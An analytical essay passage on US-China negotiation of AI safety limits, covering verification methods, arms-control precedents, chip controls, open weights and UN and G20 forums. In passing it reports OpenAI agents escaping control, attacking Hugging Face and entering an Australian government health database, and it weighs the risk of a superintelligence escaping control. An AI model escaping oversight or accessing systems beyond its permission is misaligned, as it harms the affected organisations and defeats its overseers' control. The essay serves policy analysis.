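A registry of data centers would also serve as a list of targets. Beijing would be giving Washington the addresses of the sites Washington would most want to sabotage in a crisis, along with details of their power and cooling. The registry would add more risk for small sites than for the largest ones, which satellites can find anyway.

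The usual technical proposal is to reveal only whether the rival is keeping the rule. The two governments agree on a narrow claim, for example that certain chips ran only approved models, and the equipment shows whether it is true without disclosing the model, the training data or the customers. In *Racing to the Precipice*, open knowledge of capabilities makes a close race more reckless. This kind of check could ease that worry, because a government could learn that its rival was within the limit without learning how far ahead the rival was.

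But the two sides then have to trust the equipment. The host may suspect that a sensor is spying on it, while the visitor may suspect that the host has tampered with it. Arms controllers partly address this by having one side supply several identical devices and letting the other pick some to install and some to take apart. Joint development would help too. Amodo mentions the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests on each other's territory to try out their methods.

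IFP describes a more ambitious idea, an AI inspector that reads everything in a data center, reports only whether the company broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped. The two countries would find it hard to choose an inspector they both trusted. Neither would want the other's model on its most secret computers, and a model that its makers could not fully control would be a poor inspector.

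### Missiles and germs

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the most encouraging precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. They exchanged lists of missiles and sites, sent inspectors to confirm the lists, and watched each other destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991. At first, each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year. Once the inspectors named a declared site, the host had nine hours to get them there.

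Each side also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. At Votkinsk, the Soviet Union was still building a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one. American inspectors eventually used an X-ray scanner to check the large canisters leaving the factory. They only had to confirm that the missile inside was not the banned one, without learning everything about it. A sensor in a data center would have to do a similar check, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted this one despite their bitter rivalry.

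The treaty also shows what happens when inspections stop, as they did in 2001 under its terms. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Inspectors might not have found the missile even if they had stayed, because they could visit only declared sites.

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped write it, was secretly expanding its biological weapons program at the time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected a leak but could not prove it.

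The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes and defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in 1991 and saw much that worried them, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program, shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. It had tens of thousands of employees, yet it stayed secret from the outside world for well over a decade. Satellites could photograph the buildings but couldn't show whether the tanks inside were making weapons or vaccines.

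AI resembles both cases. Large data centers, like missile factories, are big, few and hard to move. Research on better algorithms is more like biology, since a small team can do it in an ordinary building with equipment that has many innocent uses. The INF Treaty therefore suggests that rivals could police limits on large clusters, while the biological convention gives reason to doubt that they could police a ban on research. AI is also harder to police than either missiles or biology because someone can copy a forbidden model in minutes and keep it after inspectors have closed the site that made it.

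### What could they monitor now?

None of the new technical methods is mature, so the two governments would have to begin with satellites, spies and visits. IFP estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the new methods in August 2026, and called that estimate optimistic. A workshop on the subject in May drew over 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), but many of them presumably work mainly in neighboring fields such as cryptography and computer security.

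| Rule | Could a rival check it in late 2026? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the largest data centers | Yes | Chips that the owner moves elsewhere first |
| Declare new giant data centers | Mostly | Chips in existing buildings or other countries |
| Report serious AI incidents | Sometimes, after the event | Incidents that never reach a foreign network |
| Keep training below 10²⁴ operations | At declared sites, with permanent inspectors | A hidden site with about 1,000 chips |
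| Limit the share of compute used for AI research | Only roughly | False labels and unrecorded chips |
| Test models before deployment | That a test took place | Cheating, and models nobody declares |
| Get human approval before AI improves itself | No | Approval can be a formality |
| Stop research on better algorithms | No | Small teams need little equipment |

Shutting down data centers is the most drastic rule but among the easiest to check, because a data center that is off uses almost no power. A milder rule that lets the chips run but forbids some uses would need verification tools that are still in the laboratory. For this reason, IFP warns that "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reaches the same conclusion. A treaty to pause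 training today would probably mean turning data centers off, and better verification would let their owners turn them back on.

That gives even a government that doesn't want to slow down a reason to pay for the research. IFP recommends prizes for teams that cheat on a mock agreement without getting caught, and a pilot data center where all parts of the system work together. If Washington and Beijing wait until they are frightened enough to want a limit, they may have to choose between a shutdown that is very expensive for both and a promise that neither can check.

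## Would joint rules also settle the fear of imbalance?

If Washington and Beijing agreed on safety rules and could check that both followed them, each would worry less about the other losing control of a dangerous model. Each could still fear what the other would do with a model that worked perfectly. Some safety rules would not reduce that fear, and others could make it worse.

### How a safety rule can help the leader

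Suppose both countries agree to stop training new models while one is six months ahead. The leader's best model can find 90 of the 100 flaws in some common software, and the follower's can find 70. The follower would have reached 90 in about six months without the agreement, but now the leader keeps its advantage for as long as the freeze lasts, which might be ten years.

Some Chinese commentators expect something like this. The columnist Chen Xia, quoted by Asia Times, says Washington is using the AI talks to promote global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Pakistan's delegation similarly warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". It adds that the demanding safety rules OpenAI and Anthropic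 propose would be easiest for a few rich companies to meet.

Shared tests can also reveal who is ahead. Suppose both countries must hold back any model that can break into well-defended computers without human help. If an American company has to hold one back and no Chinese company does, Beijing learns that the United States has a hacking tool that China lacks. Inspectors could keep the scores secret, but people would still notice when an expected model never came out. And unless the rule also covered government use, American intelligence agencies could still use the model.

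Beijing might also gain little from a safer American superintelligence. Suppose Beijing counts a loss of control as a harm of 1 and American domination as a harm of 0.5. Suppose too that an American superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of escaping control, and that Washington will use it to dominate China if it doesn't escape. The expected harm to Beijing is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. If joint safety work cuts the chance of escape to 5 percent, the expected harm falls only to 0.525. If Beijing thought domination was as bad as a loss of control, the safety work wouldn't reduce the expected harm at all. Washington could make the same calculation about a Chinese superintelligence.

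The example assumes that the owner would certainly use its superintelligence to dominate. Most remedies for the fear of imbalance are meant to make such domination less likely or to prevent either country from being the only one to own a superintelligence.

### Equal limits

A limit can apply equally to both countries and still favor one of them.

| Rule | Effect on a six-month lead | Who has most reason to object |
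|---|---|---|
| Both stop training now | It lasts as long as the freeze | The country behind |
| Both wait 30 days before each release | It stays at six months | Neither |
| Both stop at a level that neither has reached | It disappears six months after the leader gets there | The country ahead |

A ceiling somewhat above today's models but well below superintelligence would address both fears. The conditional treaty proposed in the South China Morning Post could work this way, and so could OpenAI's idea of stopping at agreed levels of perplexity. But the United States would lose its lead and have to accept a China with equally good AI and more factories.

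That sacrifice would be smaller if the lead was going to disappear anyway. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that the United States can only postpone very powerful Chinese AI, because China already has the engineers and Washington cannot keep it short of computing power forever. Ten times as much computing power also brings the United States much less than ten times the performance. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could reply that a lead of a few months might be enough to win.

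Equal limits on computing power also favor the developer with more efficient methods. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, a developer whose methods are six months ahead gets about 1.7 times as much out of the same number of operations.

### Assurances

Each government could also promise not to use AI to overthrow the other, coerce it or disable its nuclear weapons. Brundage and Werner want American leaders to reassure Beijing that they do not mean to destabilize its authority. They think this would give Chinese leaders more room to take precautions. If Beijing saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might speed up plans to invade Taiwan or merge its AI companies into one national champion. In April 2025, Brundage and Werner did not think Beijing saw AI that way yet.

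A promise alone would run into the commitment problem, since nothing would hold a state to its word once it was far stronger. The promise also might not outlast the president who made it. Brundage and Werner think Trump's deal-making could help, because an administration that cares less about a liberal world order may find it easier to live with a Communist China. But a president who treats promises as deals may also be quicker to break them.

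Actions that require a sacrifice would be more convincing. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay to fix flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Each fix would remove a way for American hackers to break into Chinese computers, so Beijing could count it as evidence of good intentions. The evidence would be weak, though, because the fixes would also protect Americans from Chinese hackers.

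A promise not to disarm a rival is easiest to check when breaking it would require new hardware. A network of sensors for tracking submarines would take years to build, and China would probably notice parts of it. But an AI-designed attack on the systems that carry launch orders could leave no visible evidence.

### Sharing the benefits

Sharing the benefits of AI would mainly ease the fear of falling behind economically. Both governments say they want to share, but they make their offers mostly to third countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that Washington wanted its allies and partners to benefit from AI too, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to Xinhua's Chinese report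 on the speech.

But the supplier can stop sharing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the concerns of countries in Pax Silica, a US-led group formed to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. After Washington forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model in June, many of these countries wanted assurance that they would keep their access to American models. Beijing has even more reason to worry about being cut off than America's partners do.

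Some benefits, such as a published recipe for a new drug, cannot be taken back. They would make China healthier or richer, but would not protect it from a superintelligence that could defeat its army.

### Building it together

If the two countries built superintelligence together, neither would own it alone or have to race the other. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty for a halt, suggest that development might one day resume in a single project under worldwide monitoring.

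The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bomb banned first. Neither side would risk going first, and the plan failed.

A joint AI project would face the same problem of who goes first, because the leader would have to share its best methods before it knew whether the partnership would last. The country hosting the computers could also seize them in a crisis. Engineers could make every important use of the system require approval from both governments, which would stop either from using it against the other. But if the partnership broke down, both teams would leave knowing how to build most of a superintelligence, and the race would restart at a much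 more dangerous point. Other countries would also have reason to fear a system controlled only by the two strongest states.

### Should chip controls be on the table?

Washington began by restricting chipmaking machines. According to Asia Times, it barred the Dutch company ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China in 2019, and extended the ban to some older ones in 2023.

Supporters say the controls give American companies more time to be careful. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk". A chip shortage in China makes that less likely. The controls also give Washington something to trade, since loosening them was one of Xi's top requests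 that month, as Roytburg reports.

Beijing sees the same controls as containment. Fu told the Security Council that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and criticized exclusive groups that force others to take sides. He has a point about the controls, because they are meant to keep China behind. If a government restricts its rival's access to chips while proposing joint safety rules, the rival has reason to suspect that the rules are also meant to hold it back.

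MacCarthy and Schonander's proposed agenda for the talks leaves out export controls. The conditional treaty would replace the one-sided controls with equal rules for both countries. Each approach suits a different kind of rule. Reporting an escaped agent doesn't reduce either country's computing power, so the two governments can agree on it while still fighting over chips, as they did in September. A limit on training is largely a limit on the use of chips, so Beijing is unlikely to accept one while Washington can still decide how many advanced chips China gets.

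Trading the controls away is risky for Washington because the United States could not get the chips back if Beijing broke its promise. American companies could instead rent computing power to Chinese developers in monitored data centers, and Washington could suspend access if Beijing cheated. But China would then depend on American goodwill, a dependence it wants to escape.

The controls can also make an agreement harder to verify. A registry can list every Nvidia chip that China buys legally, but the controls push Chinese companies toward smuggled and domestic chips that American inspectors would have trouble counting.

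### Should China stop releasing its best models?

Chinese companies that publish their models' weights spread power to people who could not build such models themselves. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face was the victim of OpenAI's escaped agents, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest of the world. He called for more open-source AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so he has a commercial interest in this proposal.

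Open weights do less to equalize power than Delangue suggests. Tanner and colleagues report a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. If each country ran the same open-weight model on all its machines in that group, the United States could run about five times as many copies as China. Most other countries could run very few.

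Open release also makes a loss of control harder to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies. The United States might therefore ask China to ban the release of weights above an agreed level of danger. China would lose a lot from such a ban. At an expert discussion in July, someone suggested that open models had done more than Chinese diplomacy to help other countries build up their AI. Chinese companies that are short of chips would also lose a cheap way to reach customers. American companies would lose little, because they keep most of their best models closed.

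In return for limiting the copies that Washington cannot control, Beijing could ask for concessions such as regular information about the models that American companies have built but not released. Neither side could easily confirm that the other had declared everything, and a company in a third country might publish a dangerous model anyway. But the bargain might become easier with time, since participants in the July discussion noticed Chinese companies moving toward staged releases under commercial pressure.

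### What do other countries want?

An American or Chinese accident can harm countries that have no part in the incident channel. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The US-China plan would not require the United States to warn Australia of such an incident.

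Many governments are less worried about accidents than about being left behind. The organizers of the first UN dialogue on AI received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A small country could therefore welcome a free Chinese model and also want someone to stop runaway agents.

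Some countries want binding controls. Norway and Finland launched an appeal for international control of AI in September, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany and Canada, according to *Burnham*, a report from the Norwegian news agency NTB. At the Security Council, France's foreign minister compared AI to the atom and called for international regulation.

| Forum | Who takes part | What it offers | Main limit |
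|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 15 countries | Decisions that bind all UN members | The US, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | Discussion | Only one more session planned, in May 2027 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | A shared account of the evidence | Makes no policy recommendations |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed its founding agreement | Help with AI development | No Western members |
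| G20, for the proposed "Manchester Compact" | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Common standards | No power to enforce them |

### The Security Council and the UN

The Security Council meeting on September 23 was its first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power as three major threats. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. After that, he wanted ways for countries to verify each other's promises, common tests and a system for reporting serious incidents. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI also warned against concentrating the power of AI in one company or country, but Amodei's plan did not limit how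 powerful one country's AI could become.

Washington and Beijing can each veto any rule the Council tries to impose on them. Kratsios said that concern about control was no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". A year earlier he had rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Russia's representative said that each country should decide its own controls, and that talks should be between governments and rest on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but he also defended each country's free choice of technology.

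The scientific panel may be the UN's most useful contribution. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize its evidence. That caution could make its findings easier for Washington and Beijing to accept. An agreed account of how the Hugging Face attack happened would help the two governments define what counts as an incident, even if they never negotiated at the UN.

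### Rival clubs

China and the United States are each gathering other countries around their own approach. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which plans to have its headquarters in Shanghai, presents itself as a way for developing countries to share in AI. Participants in the July discussion were skeptical, and one view was that the organization was more for show than a source of clear commitments. Few African countries took part.

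Pax Silica's members cooperate on supply chains, not on rules for powerful models. It had 24 signatories by the end of June. At its summit that month, Jacob Helberg of the State Department urged governments to view AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

Chan and Alden, of the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, warn that competing Western and Chinese systems could split technical standards. Each bloc's agents might then use different identification or shutdown signals. If an agent escaped into the other bloc's systems, engineers there would have more trouble recognizing and stopping it.

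### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

Britain hopes to bring both powers into one agreement when it leads the G20 in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham proposes four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

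These guardrails cover loss of control and misuse fairly well, but they do not address what a government might do with a superintelligence that obeys it. Burnham also wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI's future, and Beijing may not welcome that phrase.

The British government plans to start with technical standards, which its AI Security Institute will publish before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. Standards are a sensible start because engineers can agree on how to test a shutdown system without settling who should lead in AI. But *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House planned to use the run-up to the summit to press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Britain could work around this by relying on existing institutes. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues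 that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

If the US and China refuse to take part, Britain could go ahead with a "coalition of the willing", a phrase from the headline of Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. Its members could share tests and warn each other about incidents, but they could not limit the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

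### Two countries first, or everyone?

The case for starting with the United States and China is mainly practical. Together they have about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a bilateral limit would cover most of the immediate danger. Two governments can also agree more easily than many. If each of the G20's 21 members had an independent 90 percent chance of accepting a text, the chance that two given members both accept it would be 81 percent, but the chance that all 21 do would be about 11 percent. Real governments influence one another, so the odds for a large group could be better or worse.

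A bilateral limit might not hold for long. If the rest of the world pooled its 10 percent of the computing power and kept improving its methods threefold each year, in a little under two years it could match what America's 75 percent can do with today's methods. Countries are unlikely to pool all their computers, so the gap would probably close more slowly. But the two powers would eventually need others to join, and they already need help from the countries that make chips or host data centers.

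Chatham House (2026) argued in March that national competition makes wider coordination close to impossible, and that governments should prepare to act after an AI crisis. Later events give this some support. The US and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel in September, two months after the Hugging Face attack. However, they had already agreed to talk in May, so the attack was not the only reason. Even after the attack, they agreed only to communicate, not to limit anything.

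Nuclear diplomacy suggests a way to combine the two approaches. In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a wider group of countries. States without nuclear weapons won changes, including a stronger promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. But the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while any other country that joined had to give up the option of building them. India considered this unequal and refused to join.

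Washington and Beijing could likewise draft a limit on AI together and then open it to other countries, which would probably ask for computing power and a say in the rules in return for joining. Some of them could bargain hard, because the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes the chips, and Malaysia hosts data centers that Chinese companies can use.
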